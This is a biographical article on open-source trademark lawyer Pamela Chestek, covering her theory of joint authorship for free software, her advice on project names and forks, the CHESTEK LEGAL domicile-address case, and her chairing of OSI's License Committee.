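# Pamela Chestek, trademark and open-source lawyer

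## Education, in-house work and the founding of Chestek Legal

Pamela Chestek is an American trademark and copyright lawyer who advises the makers of open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. She runs her own firm, Chestek Legal. She sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that approves open-source licenses, from April 2019 to March 2025, according to the organization's *OSI Board of Directors*.

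Since 2008, Chestek has worked on the legal questions that anyone who publishes software for reuse has to settle in advance: what others may do with the work, whether they may keep its name, and who can object if they break the terms. The same questions apply to AI models released for reuse. Much of her writing is about the ownership issues behind these questions.

### Copyright, trademarks and open-source licenses

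Copyright arises as soon as an author writes something down. It gives the author control over copying, changing and distributing the work, so a stranger can read code on a public website but needs permission to reuse it. With an open-source license, the owner grants that permission to everybody in advance. Chestek (2013), in *Who Owns the Open Source Project Name?*, describes the license as a unilateral contract, which users accept by complying with its conditions, so the owner may not know who they are. Permissive licenses such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 have few conditions, chiefly that users keep the copyright notice. Other licenses have a copyleft condition, which requires anyone who shares a modified version to share it on the same terms.

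A trademark is a name or sign that buyers use to identify the source of a product. In the United States, it belongs to whoever used it first, and registration only recognizes an existing right. Chestek explains that American law also resists joint ownership of trademarks because a mark is supposed to identify a single source. Copyright has no such rule, and hundreds of people can hold rights in the same program.

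Permission to copy the code does not include permission to use the name. Version 2.0 of the Apache License states this explicitly, and Chestek thinks the same is true of licenses that don't mention trademarks. A company can therefore lawfully copy a program, change it and sell the result, but may infringe the trademark if it uses the original name.

Two American organizations promote the principles behind these licenses. The Free Software Foundation argues that sharing software gives citizens power and lets them help their neighbors. OSI makes a more businesslike case based on quality, reliability and cost. Lawyers who prefer not to take sides use the term "free and open source software", or FOSS. OSI also maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD), ten criteria that a license must meet before OSI will approve it. Among other things, the program must come with its source code, the form in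 which programmers write and read it, and the license must allow people to modify the program and distribute their versions. The OSD also prohibits field-of-use restrictions, so a license that forbids commercial or military use does not qualify, whatever its author's reasons.

### Career

Chestek's first degree was in fine arts, from Penn State. She then earned a law degree at the Western New England University School of Law, according to *Pamela Chestek*, her 2025 speaker page for FOSDEM, a yearly open-source conference in Brussels. According to an older FOSDEM biography, she worked as an in-house lawyer at Reebok, the shoe and clothing maker; Progress Software; and Red Hat, which built its business on the open-source operating system Linux. The biographies give no years for Reebok or Progress Software. She began her open-source work at Red Hat in 2008, according to the Open Source Initiative's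 *Pamela Chestek*, a candidate statement from the GNOME Foundation, which nominated her for a second term on the initiative's board.

She also taught a course on trademark law and unfair competition for several years as an adjunct professor. Her Opensource.com author page, *Pam Chestek*, lists this job at Western New England, where she had studied.

None of these biographies gives a founding year for Chestek Legal, but she must have opened it between joining Red Hat, no later than 2008, and February 2013, when she spoke at FOSDEM on how to share a trademark. The conference program listed her as principal of Chestek Legal in Raleigh, North Carolina. The firm's name later led to her own case over the Trademark Office's demand for a domicile address. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024, as TTABlog's *Chestek PLLC Files Cert Petition for Supreme Court Review* (2024) records.

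Chestek became a board-certified specialist in trademark law in North Carolina. The State Bar there published an undated piece in which Timberlake, Chestek and colleagues gave other lawyers practical advice, and Chestek covered naming software. She observed that the internet had finally led companies to make up words for their product names, which trademark lawyers had never managed to get them to do. Companies wanted a matching domain name, and most ordinary words were taken. She said the internet also made the lawyer's job harder, because software goes on sale all over the world at once and the first search for conflicting names has to be international. But a software company can change a bad name fairly quickly, she noted, because its goods and marketing are all code.

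Chestek later moved to California. Her Southern California Linux Expo biography places the firm in Raleigh and lists no California bar admission. Her Opensource.com page places her in Raleigh while she was on the OSI board, which suggests that she moved after April 2019. By February 2025 she had joined the California bar, and the Copyright Society now places the firm in Greater Sacramento. She can practice in five states and the District of Columbia. LexLab, a program at UC Law San Francisco, lists her as a research fellow and as a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners whose restatements of the law American courts often cite.

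### From "protectionist and maximalist" to open source

Chestek told Opensource.com in September 2013 that she did not start out as an advocate of sharing, at least not in her practice. The account appears in *Open source under the lens of an intellectual property lawyer*.

In law school, Chestek began to doubt the usual rationale for the clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress grant patents and copyrights. Teachers present the clause as a bargain. People will not create without the prospect of payment, so the public gives them exclusive rights for a time and gets new works in return. Chestek's own urge to create came from within, and as far as she could see the same was true of everyone she knew. She did not object to payment, but she did not believe it was the only incentive. Open source seemed to confirm her doubt as it became prominent. In 1999 or 2000, during its rise, she interviewed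 Q. Todd Dickinson, then the head of the Patent and Trademark Office, and asked about the incentive model, though by 2013 she could no longer remember his answer.

The doubt did not immediately change how she worked. She said law schools teach lawyers to be "protectionist and maximalist", and she practiced that way for a number of years. Her approach changed at Red Hat, a very successful company that did not enforce its copyrights and encouraged everyone to share. Working there made her ask what copyright and trademark were each for, and where the law set their limits. She came to think that open development was a better way to make software, stressing that a company gives its improvements back and gains everyone else's in return. When she left to start her own practice, she wanted to keep working with open-source communities because she agreed with them and found the legal problems interesting.

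Chestek was speaking from memory and in a friendly setting. The interviewer worked at Red Hat, and she was about to give a conference talk with Red Hat's director of global brand strategy. Even so, she did not present her experience as a conversion, saying that whether to share a work is an individual choice and that not everything creative should come out of collaboration. She is similarly reserved about her own blog, which she publishes under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy the posts with credit but not alter them. A software license with that restriction would not meet the Open Source Definition.

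When another site republished one of Chestek's posts without her name, her first thought was "they're ripping me off!" A friend wrote to the site, which quickly added the credit. Chestek concluded that a sense of ownership is as natural as the urge to create, and that it causes conflicts even among people who believe in sharing. She also realized that she would not have minded the copying if the site had credited her. American copyright law restricts copying but protects the right to credit only for a narrow class of visual art.

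### The blog and the law reviews

Chestek's blog, *Property, Intangible*, focuses narrowly on who owns a copyright, trademark or patent and who has a license to it. It had just passed its fifth anniversary at the time of the interview, so she began it in 2008, the same year she started working in open source. She told Opensource.com that she reads court cases like novels, for the double-dealing and the family betrayals, and joked that the blog had three readers.

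Few of the disputes involve software. Two television companies made a telenovela together and later fought over whether an agreement about a sequel had also transferred the copyright in the original season, which it had. A wedding-dress designer and her former employer both claimed the social media accounts she had used in the job. In the case of the Rascals, a band formed in 1965, Chestek asked whether one member of a group can abandon a share of its trademark, and she thought something about the decision was not right. Her post *Not Enough Ownership* is about a film company that accused a man of downloading its movie. The company had made the film and registered the copyright, but its deals with sales agents left open whether it still owned enough of the rights to sue. Another post, *Owning an Invention vs. Owning a Patent*, starts from a university employee's invention related to Alzheimer's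 disease.

These stories often involve people who made something together, or a business with one owner and careless records, with no clear document establishing who would own the result. In one post, Chestek advised choosing business partners carefully, or at least having an agreement with them. Open-source projects are an extreme case of this problem, since their contributors may never meet and often sign nothing. The blog occasionally covered open source directly, as in a post in *Pamela Chestek*, the archive of her posts, about a trademark win for the SCO Group, a company notorious among Linux developers for its copyright lawsuits.

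She also wrote for Opensource.com about branding for TEDx conferences and about using archaic legal doctrines such as barratry, the stirring up of groundless lawsuits, against "trolls". *What's not wrong with PIPA and SOPA* looked for merit in two anti-piracy bills that much of the open-source world opposed, which is consistent with her having revised her views without replacing them all.

Her scholarly work examines ownership in free software. *Who Owns the Open Source Project Name?*, which covers trademarks, appeared in *The Trademark Reporter* in 2013, following an earlier version in the *International Free and Open Source Software Law Review*. A later article discusses the copyright in the code.

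### Who owns code that thousands of people wrote?

In *A Theory of Joint Authorship for Free and Open Source Software Projects*, Chestek (2017) challenged the belief, which she described as common, that each contributor to a project is the sole owner of the copyright in his or her own addition. The article later appeared in the *Colorado Technology Law Journal* (Chestek, 2018).

On the common view, a program grows as a chain of derivative works. One programmer writes the first version, a second changes it as the license allows and owns the changes, and a third changes the result and owns those changes. The chain can get very long. Chestek's 2013 article cites a count of 9,784 developers from 1,064 organizations who added code to Linux between 2005 and 2012.

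American courts may disagree. In some cases about films, which also have many contributors, judges have looked for the "master minds" who planned the work and decided what went into it. According to the summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, this reasoning could leave many contributors to a software project with no copyright. The project might have a single owner, even though nobody had signed any rights away.

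Chestek's alternative was joint authorship. US law defines a joint work as one whose authors intend to merge their contributions into "inseparable or interdependent parts of a unitary whole", in the words of the statute as O'Reilly's *Joint Works* gives them. Two playwrights who write one play make inseparable contributions. Code, Chestek argued, is interdependent: the pieces are separate but need one another to work. Each author would then own a share of the whole program, where the common view gives each of them sole title to a few lines. (The argument is about American law, and Google's guide to the subject notes that joint authorship differs from country to country.)

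Developers had reason to dislike this idea because a joint owner can normally license the whole work without asking the others. A company that had broken a copyleft license would therefore need permission from only one author. In *how much right do I have on my project*, a 2007 discussion on an OSI mailing list, one participant worried that joint ownership might let a significant contributor relicense an entire program under any terms.

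Chestek replied that joint owners have this freedom only where they have not agreed otherwise, and that an open-source license is such an agreement. An author who sold a side deal would be liable to the others. This seems right as between the authors, but it may not settle the matter for the company, since a claim against the author who made the deal would not by itself cancel the company's permission.

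There was also a procedural worry that nobody could enforce the license of a large project if every joint author had to take part in the lawsuit. Chestek answered that when the aim of a suit is to make someone comply with the license, the outcome is the same however many authors take part.

She also saw advantages in joint authorship over the common view. Any joint author could act against a violation anywhere in the program, without having to show that the violator had copied his or her own lines. Contributors who sue mainly to collect money would have less to gain, because they would have to notify their co-authors and share the proceeds. A single author would find it even harder to argue that he or she could revoke the license. Projects would have less need for contributor license agreements, the contracts that some ask newcomers to sign. Copyright registration, a real nuisance for programmers,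 might also become easier and more timely. The Copyright Society lists Chestek for a panel on the difficulties of registering source code, including how to identify the version, disclaim other people's code, and handle code generated by AI tools.

The film cases are probably the weak point of the argument. A court looking for a "master mind" could find one in many software projects, where a single maintainer, whom programmers call a "benevolent dictator", has the final say over what goes in. The court might then reject both joint authorship and the chain of separate owners. Such a ruling would be easiest to reach for small projects. In a survey that Chestek cites in the 2013 article, more than half of active projects had only one contributor, and 87 percent had five or fewer people adding code in a year.

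She concluded that joint ownership "changes very little in practice", because the license already sets out what everyone may do. On AcaWiki's reading, the theory is valuable as preparation. Courts have decided very few cases about free software, and one bad ruling on authorship could disrupt arrangements that thousands of projects rely on.

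## Trademarks for free software and the CHESTEK LEGAL case

Chestek has worked on the names of open-source projects since at least December 2009. That month, as a Red Hat lawyer, she led a trademark session at a conference for users and developers of Fedora, a version of Linux (Internet News, *Fedora, open source trademarks and FUD*, 2009). She later represented the GNOME Foundation, which supports a free desktop for Linux, in a trademark dispute with Groupon (Willis, *Trademarks for open-source projects*, 2016). She also wrote an Editor's Note for the July–August 2025 issue of *The Trademark Reporter*, the journal of the International Trademark Association (INTA).

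### Selling what anyone can copy

In *How Does Heinz Have 80% of a Commodity Market?*, a talk at FOSDEM, Chestek (2025) described free software as a commodity, a good that is the same whoever supplies it. A company that has licensed its copyrights and patents to everyone can't charge for access, and its trademark is the only exclusive right it can still use in full.

The ketchup comparison comes from Robert Young, a founder of Red Hat, which had to make money from an operating system that others could copy exactly. Young thought Heinz had 80 percent of the ketchup market because it had taught buyers what ketchup should taste like, not because its ketchup tasted better. Its advertising turned a fault, ketchup that barely pours, into a sign of quality. Chestek added the example of Morton Salt, which she buys even though she knows it is identical to every other salt.

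A software company has more to offer than a salt company. It may know the code better than its rivals do, build it more reliably, adapt it faster for a customer, or have some influence over the project's direction. Chestek advised founders to work out first what they add, because buyers will come to associate that with the name. She suspected that companies that give up open source for a license they can charge for lack imagination, though she said she might be wrong. She quoted Mick Jagger's remark that musicians made good money from records only between about 1970 and 1997; for centuries before that, they had earned a living without selling copies.

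The comparison shows that a business can support itself through its name, but not that most can. Red Hat, her main example from software, built on existing code, so it never had the option of selling licenses to Linux. A trademark also doesn't stop a rival with a stronger brand from selling the same code under its own name.

Chestek also sees risks in relying on a brand. A company that takes its project's name gains a reputation without having to build its own, but it shares the blame if the software fails and causes billions of dollars of damage. She also criticized the conduct of Automattic, the company behind WordPress, in its fight with the hosting company WP Engine. The WordPress terms once stated that everyone was free to use the abbreviation "WP", and a later version included a request not to confuse people with it. Chestek thought Automattic was using its trademark as leverage for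 reasons other than infringement, which was perhaps "not quite right".

The post *Trademark Undefined* (2022) raises a broader objection, describing trademarks as a large part of what companies such as Red Hat and Chef withhold from the public. It argues that a license that gave up trademark claims would be more permissive, and that no common open-source license does so. Chestek agrees that the name is what such companies keep, but disagrees that it belongs with the other restrictions, because copyright and patents exist to reward producers, while trademark law exists to protect buyers from confusion. Google's *Trademarks in Open Source* similarly reasons that enforcement limits the use of a name and leaves people free to use the code. For this reason Chestek rejects schemes for "copyleft" trademarks, which she heard often in the early 2010s. The idea persisted, and DebConf's *Open Source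 Project Trademarks* (2020) announced a discussion of how to apply the Open Source Definition to project names.

Her distinction correctly explains why trademark law exists, but a name can both protect buyers and give its owner a commercial advantage, and the Heinz talk is mostly about that advantage.

### How an owner can lose a name by sharing it

Buyers expect goods sold under a trademark to be much like those they bought under it before. The quality has to be predictable, but not necessarily high. An owner who lets other people use the mark must therefore control the quality of what they sell under it. Permission without control is called a "naked license", and in the United States an owner who grants one generally loses the mark.

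This is awkward for open source, because anyone may change the product and pass it on. If a project also lets them keep the name, users can no longer tell what they will get. In her 2013 FOSDEM talk, *How to Share a Trademark*, Chestek added that trademark law is based on the idea that an owner is a formal organization with someone in charge, whereas many projects are loose groups that make decisions together.

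In *Who Owns the Project Name?*, the first version of her 2013 article, Chestek illustrates the danger with the Freecycle Network, whose members give unwanted things to strangers. Volunteers ran its local groups and made decisions by survey and discussion, as many software projects do. The network let a group in Sunnyvale, California, use its name, telling it by email only that the use must not be commercial. The two later fell out, and the network ordered the group to stop using the name. To show control, the network cited in court its rule that listings be free, legal and suitable for all ages, and its shared "Freecycle Ethos". In 2010 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that these did not amount to control and that the network had abandoned its trademarks, including a distinctive logo.

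The court did not say how much control would have been enough. In 2013, Chestek wrote that no court had ever considered quality control over software of any kind, so her advice is openly speculative. She suggests using a project's ordinary practices as evidence of control. Most projects have an official repository, and only a few people, the committers, decide what goes into it. A project may also hold back a release that has critical bugs. These practices show control over a product, whereas Freecycle offered only a service. Instructions about the logo's design or the ® symbol do not help, because they govern how the mark looks rather than how good the software is.

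Versions of the software made by other people are a harder case. Some advocates proposed a public trademark license, open to anyone who met its conditions. Trademark law does not provide for licensees unknown to the owner, and Chestek warned that such a license might provoke a court challenge. She nevertheless saw no fundamental problem with it. If the conditions are clear enough that anyone who follows them will produce software of the expected quality, buyers get what the law is meant to guarantee them.

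Projects had already set different rules for using their names. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, allowed its name only on unmodified copies. The Document Foundation allowed small changes, such as translations and extra fonts, to its LibreOffice office software. OpenStack, a cloud computing project, planned to require products to pass a test suite. The Perl Foundation required an individual agreement, which Chestek considered the safest route. She could not predict whether the looser policies would survive in court. She also started a set of model guidelines that any project could adapt.

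Willis reports that Chestek told a California conference in 2016 that the US Trademark Act does not require owners to pursue every infringer to keep a mark, though many people believe it does. The real danger of too little enforcement is that a name becomes the ordinary word for a kind of product, as "ethernet" did. She wondered whether "Linux" might also become generic.

Control also helps a court decide who owns a name after a dispute, though American judges have no settled test. In 2006 Chestek proposed one for all such disputes, based on what the parties had agreed, who was responsible for quality, and who consumers believed was behind the product. Several courts acknowledged the proposal, but by 2013 none had formally adopted it. One of these courts heard a case about LunaTrex, a team that entered a competition to land a robot on the moon and then split, with each side claiming the name.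 The judge found that the members had unintentionally formed a partnership and that a trademark could not be divided, and barred both sides from using the name. An open-source project that hasn't put in writing who owns its name runs the same risk.

### What a fork may call itself

The best-known dispute over the name of a modified program involved Debian, a volunteer-made version of Linux that included a modified copy of Firefox. Producing OSS, a handbook on running open-source projects, describes how the license allowed Debian's changes, but Mozilla objected to its use of the Firefox name, and Debian renamed its version Iceweasel.

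A listener at the Heinz talk asked whether Mozilla would have had a case, since it had no financial tie to Debian. Chestek answered that the tie was not the issue. From Mozilla's point of view, the altered browser was not authentic, so calling it Firefox would mislead people about its source. She compared this to putting diamonds around the face of a cheap watch and calling it a Rolex.

On her account, a fork of Firefox needs a name that does not suggest that Mozilla made or approved it. Its developers may still mention Firefox when referring to Mozilla's browser, for instance in a comparison, because the law lets people use a trademark to talk about the owner's product. They may also keep the old name inside the program where removing it would break something. Chestek's example was a project whose commands are called FooBuild and FooRun. Other people's scripts rely on those commands, so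 she thought the owner could not make a fork's developers rename them. She cautioned that no American court had ruled on any of this and that other lawyers might disagree.

Names that resemble the original are common too. NHibernate, for example, is a version of Hibernate for a different programming platform, and programmers can tell from the name that the two are related. Chestek expected that projects would have to abandon this practice as they grew.

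The main objection to her view came from Joe Buck, a reader of Willis's article, who wrote that trademarks protect a project's reputation only while the right people own them. After a fork, the name often stays with a party in conflict with the people who do the work. Chestek had given an example in the same talk. When the main developers of Hudson left to start their own version, Oracle told them they could not use the name, so they called it Jenkins. Trademark law let Oracle keep the Hudson name, and users who trusted it got a program without the developers who had earned that trust, which is a problem for an argument based on protecting users.

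Chestek advises projects to settle ownership early. She urged them to register their names, partly because registration forces members to discuss who owns what, a conversation she thought could be worth more than the registration itself. When the founder of Vert.x moved from VMware to Red Hat, VMware demanded control of the project's accounts and website. Everyone eventually agreed to hand the project to the independent Eclipse Foundation. The Hudson developers would not have had to rename their project if it had had a neutral owner, but it is much easier to agree on such an owner before a dispute than after it.

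Some licenses create the reverse problem by making people keep a trademark they might prefer to remove. Programmers call this "badgeware". In her 2014 FOSDEM talk, *Why Licenses Requiring Use of Trademarks are Non-Free*, Chestek argued that such licenses fail both the Open Source Definition and the Free Software Foundation's "four freedoms" to run, study, change and share a program. She thought their drafters had stretched the idea of credit too far. A notice of who wrote the original code stays true however much the code changes, while a trademark on a modified version may wrongly suggest that the original maker stands behind it. Her examples included the Common Public Attribution License, which OSI had approved. She joined OSI's board in 2019.

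### The address rule

The CHESTEK LEGAL case concerns what the US Patent and Trademark Office may require of applicants and whether it must consult the public first. In February 2019, the office proposed requiring applicants living abroad to hire an American lawyer, because it was receiving many improper foreign applications and could discipline American lawyers who filed them.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final text, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The final text may differ from the draft but must be a "logical outgrowth" of it. The act exempts some rules, including those on an agency's own procedure. The office maintained that its proposal was exempt but invited comments anyway.

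The draft defined "domicile" as a person's permanent legal residence and let the office ask for information to establish whether an applicant needed an American lawyer. The final rule, published in July 2019, required every applicant, American or foreign, to give a domicile address and keep it current. For a business, this meant its principal place of business. Until then a post office box had been enough. Critics called this the "tell us where you sleep at night" rule. Grossman and Shapiro point out in the firm's later *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that the office had promised in the draft no new reporting requirements and no effect on people living in the United States.

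Chestek first challenged the requirement for a client, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects. In September 2019 she asked the office to suspend it, raising privacy concerns and arguing that the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of the draft. The office decided against her in March 2020 but did not mail its answer until August 2021, a delay it blamed on the pandemic.

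In May 2020, her firm applied to register CHESTEK LEGAL and gave a post office box as its address. The examiner refused the application. The firm appealed to the trademark office's appeal board, admitting that it had not complied with the address rule but arguing that the rule was invalid. It said it had no interest in the office's measures for keeping addresses private and wanted only to contest the requirement. The board upheld the refusal in March 2022.

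### Why the Federal Circuit upheld the rule

The firm then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Andrew Grossman of Baker & Hostetler argued the case as outside counsel, with two colleagues. On February 13, 2024, three judges unanimously ruled for the office. Lourie wrote the opinion, *In re Chestek PLLC* (2024).

The firm first argued that the office had been required to give notice of the address rule and had not done so. It called the rule substantive, because an applicant who withholds an address cannot get a registration. Lourie replied that almost any procedural rule can affect the outcome in this way, and that a rule is substantive only if it changes the standards by which the office judges a trademark, such as whether the mark is distinctive or in commercial use. The address rule changed only what applicants had to tell the office about themselves, so it was procedural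 and exempt from the notice requirement.

Alternatively, the firm argued that the Patent Act required the office to consult the public even on procedural rules. The Act says the office must make its regulations "in accordance with section 553", the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that sets out notice and comment. The firm cited similar wording in the Food Stamp Act, but Lourie noted that the wording was not identical and that courts had continued to apply section 553's procedural and good-cause exceptions to food stamp rules. The court had also already exempted the office's interpretive rules under the same Patent Act provision. Because the judges found that the office did not have to give notice, they did not decide whether the draft had given enough.

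The second argument was that the rule was arbitrary because the office had barely explained it and had ignored privacy, including the safety of domestic violence victims and the position of homeless people. Lourie accepted as adequate the office's explanation that it could not tell who needed an American lawyer without knowing where applicants lived. He rejected the privacy objection because nobody had raised it while the rule was under discussion, and a court judges an agency on the information the agency had at the time.

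This last point is the least satisfying part of the decision, because people had little reason to object to a requirement that the draft did not contain. Some commenters did warn that foreign applicants would give false American addresses, but a domestic applicant reading the draft would have had no reason to think about home addresses.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

In May 2024 the firm asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It no longer disputed that the rule was procedural and relied on the Patent Act alone. The Federal Circuit had long held that the act's rulemaking provision allows the office to make only procedural rules. Congress added the reference to section 553 to that provision in 1999. Grossman and Shapiro argued that this amendment would have achieved nothing if the exemption for procedural rules still applied.

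In *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues argued for the government that a reference to section 553 brings in the whole section, including its exceptions. On the firm's reading, they argued, the office would have to consult the public before updating its telephone numbers. They wrote that the amendment still had a use because section 553 also lets people petition to change a rule, as Chestek herself had done. They added that a win would not help the firm, because the office had invited comments, the final rule was a logical outgrowth of the draft, and a separate trademark statute also authorized the rule.

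In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Grossman and Shapiro responded that the office was already subject to section 553 before 1999, including the right to petition, so the government's reading still left the amendment without effect. This is a strong point, and the government had no complete answer to it. Its better argument was that the case might come out the same way regardless. The firm disputed that too, but the Federal Circuit had never decided whether the draft gave enough notice, so a Supreme Court ruling might not have changed the result.

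Five groups of supporters filed briefs, and most were concerned with more than home addresses. *Five Amicus Briefs in Support of Chestek PLLC Petition* (Welch, 2024) lists the Cato Institute with the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, the Bar Association of the District of Columbia, and the International Game Developers Association with a company called Codemiko Project. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, also filed. Cato and its partner defended public participation in lawmaking. The New Civil Liberties Alliance stressed how much the office's decisions affect the economy, and IEEE-USA feared that small businesses would lose their say on patent rules. One anonymous reader of Welch's blog, however, asked how a comment period would have changed the rule and called it "a weird one to go after".

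The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 7, 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *Chestek PLLC v. Vidal*, 2024). The refusal did not decide who was right, but it left the Federal Circuit's ruling and the address rule in force. Prelogar and colleagues wrote that August that applicants generally still had to give a street address, though they could ask for a waiver. Since December 2019, the office's stated policy had been to keep domicile addresses out of its public records and publish a separate mailing address, which could be a post office box, but that protection was not reliable. The petition by Grossman and Shapiro cites a June 2023 post in which Carl Oppedahl, a critic of the rule, accused the office of breaking its promise to protect the addresses. Another anonymous reader of Welch's blog wrote that the office had given notice of a breach affecting some clients' addresses. The Federal Circuit's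 ruling also lets the office tighten or drop the requirement without asking the public first.

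## Reviewing licenses at the Open Source Initiative

Chestek joined OSI's board on April 1, 2019, in a seat voted on by affiliate organizations such as the GNOME Foundation. The vote is advisory, and the sitting board appointed her for three years, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Thursday, March 28, 2019 Minutes* (2019). The GNOME Foundation, her former client in the Groupon dispute, proposed her for a second term in 2022. OSI limits directors to six consecutive years, and she reached that limit in March 2025.

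She chaired the License Committee for nearly all of that time. The board appointed her in May 2019 by nine votes to none, with Chestek abstaining, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, 2019 Spring Face to Face* (2019). Three other directors, Elana Hashman, Chris Lamb and Simon Phipps, joined her on the committee, which could make recommendations but not decisions. In January 2025, with her term about to end, the board appointed Josh Berkus as the next chair. The Open Source Initiative's minutes (2025) include praise for her work in collecting feedback and building consensus.

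### From submission to vote

Anyone who wants OSI to approve a license sends it to a public mailing list, license-review, where anyone may comment. Early drafts go to a second list, license-discuss. The committee weighs the comments and sends the board a recommendation. The board then votes, and the chair reports the result to the list. The board can approve or reject a license. It can also withhold approval if the text needs reworking and the submitter seems willing and able to do it, according to OSI's review page from 2021.

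In *Evolving the License Review process for OSI*, Chestek (2019) announced the first changes within three weeks of becoming chair. The directors thought the mailing list did not represent every view of open-source licensing and that offensive or repetitive messages were driving people away. They appointed more moderators, who would also press submitters to answer unanswered questions.

The same message described a "minor" change to the approval rule. Until then, the rule on OSI's website had required both compliance with the Open Source Definition and "sufficient consensus" in the community. Under the new wording, OSI only had to take the discussion into account. The change seems more than minor, because determined opponents on the list could use the old rule to argue that a license could not pass.

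The committee also began to publish its reasons, a decision Chestek reported to the board in June 2019 (Open Source Initiative, *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Friday, June 14, 2019*, 2019). Her 2022 candidate profile, published by the Open Source Initiative, credits her with these written summaries, but the profile came from the organization nominating her, and the minutes describe a decision of the whole committee. The summaries were an improvement because submitters could see which of several hundred emails had mattered to the committee.

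Complaints about the license review process continued. In the abstract of her FOSDEM 2023 talk, *Open Source Initiative*, Chestek acknowledged that critics had called the process unpredictable, hard to navigate and reliant on undisclosed requirements. According to FOSS Force (2023), OSI had set up a working group in 2020 to fix these problems, and Chestek wrote the January 2023 article announcing the group's proposals. She collected objections at the FOSDEM session and opened a four-month comment period in *License Review working group asks for community input on its recommendations* (Chestek, 2023).

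The main proposal was to treat old and new licenses differently. The Open Source Initiative's *The License Review working group asks for community input on its recommendations* defined a "legacy" license as one that more than twenty projects with unrelated maintainers had used for at least five years. OSI would consider only whether such a license met the Open Source Definition, judging it as written and in light of its history and how people commonly understood it. For a new license, the submitter would also have to compare it with the closest approved license, describe any legal review, and show that somebody else might use it.

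Chestek presented the proposal to the board in June 2023, and the directors approved it after small edits to the definition of "legacy", according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2023). The Open Source Initiative's *How the OSI checks if new licenses comply with the Open Source Definition* no longer includes the figure of twenty projects in that definition, and instead requires "widespread use" by unaffiliated entities. That leaves more to the committee's judgment, although the reform was meant to make decisions predictable. The working group never reached the question of withdrawing approval from old licenses, and OSI gave that question to a separate group.

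### What a new license has to show

In October 2025, after leaving the board, Chestek explained the standards in a conference talk, which the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) summarizes. She said that most problems involve three requirements of the Open Source Definition. Some licenses give people too few rights over modified versions, some discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavor, and some restrict software other than the program being licensed.

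A new license that avoids these problems can still fail. Chestek listed five more things that reviewers look for:

- Anyone can use the license, not just the organization that wrote it.
- It gives the original author no special privileges.
- The drafting is clear and exact.
- People can comply with it in practice.
- It fills a real gap in the existing licenses.

The working group used the Server Side Public License as its example of a license that fails on compliance. In the group's view, the license's copyleft condition reached so far that nobody could currently meet it.

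The last test is the furthest from the Definition, which does not require a license to be useful. A license can therefore give users every freedom that the Definition protects and still not get approval. The test has a practical purpose, since lawyers have to read each additional license and it may conflict with the others. Chestek cited versions 2 and 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license. Each requires a combined program to carry its own terms, so developers can't merge code that is under version 2 alone with code under version 3.

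The OSC License 1.1 is the clearest example of a license meant to fill a gap. It was written for the German city of Solingen because lawyers had long doubted whether the MIT license's limit on liability was enforceable under German law. OSI approved the license, which could be useful well beyond Solingen because the same doubt affects anyone who publishes software under German law.

OSI also approved the Blue Oak Model License, a permissive license then about five years old. Chestek called it "somewhat controversial but valid" without explaining the controversy. The gap test is probably hardest for permissive licenses to pass, because MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 already cover most of what their users would want. A colleague of Chestek's presented the committee's recommendation at the board meeting that approved the license, according to OSI minutes.

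Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, wanted a license with special liability disclaimers for healthcare software. A disclaimer limits what users can claim from the author but does not forbid any use, so the idea did not obviously conflict with the Open Source Definition. But the group's lawyers could not produce a workable text and withdrew the license.

The "Irrevocable MIT" license was meant to stop authors from relicensing their code or removing it from public view. Among other things, it required perpetual hosting, which no individual or company can guarantee, so it failed the compliance test. Another submitter withdrew a version of the BSD license because it duplicated an existing license.

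Chestek thought most submitters meant well but had trouble turning their goals into legal text. An author can't easily correct mistakes in a license once people have released software under it. Some submissions had more basic defects. According to Open Source Initiative minutes, she presented the committee's case at one meeting against the YATeam Public License, which allowed restrictions that the Open Source Definition forbids and had an unintelligible English version.

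### The Cryptographic Autonomy License

Chestek's hardest decision as chair concerned the Cryptographic Autonomy License (CAL), which the lawyer Van Lindberg had carefully drafted for Holo, a company building a "distributed cloud" in which users' own computers do the work of a central server. In such a system, the source code may not be enough to make users independent. Someone who can copy the program but can't retrieve messages, files or encryption keys from whoever was running it has to start from scratch.

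Meeker (2020) explains in *Cryptographic Autonomy License Approved by OSI* that the CAL adds a condition about data to an ordinary copyleft license. Anyone who uses the software to provide a service must give each user a free copy of that user's data in a common electronic format. The provider may not use encryption keys or other technical measures to keep users from controlling their data.

Lindberg submitted the first version in April 2019, shortly before Chestek became chair. The Open Source Initiative's *Rationale Cryptographic Autonomy License* (2019) gives two reasons why the committee recommended against it. The license made special provision for people subject to the European Union's data protection law but not for those under similar laws elsewhere, which the committee considered discrimination. It also relied on "public performance", a term from American copyright law that courts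 in other countries might interpret very differently.

The committee left three other questions open. The first version extended copyleft to code written from scratch if that code copied the program's interface, the set of commands other software uses to work with it. OSI had recently told the US Supreme Court that copyright should not cover such interfaces. The license also required people who had not changed the program to offer its source code to anyone who interacted with it, even someone filling in a newsletter form on a website. Finally, the committee's members disagreed about whether an open-source license should contain anything like the data condition.

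Lindberg revised the text several times. In December 2019, at the committee's request, he narrowed the definition of user data to the data a person needs to run an independent copy of the program in substantially the same way. The person must also own the data or have some other right to it.

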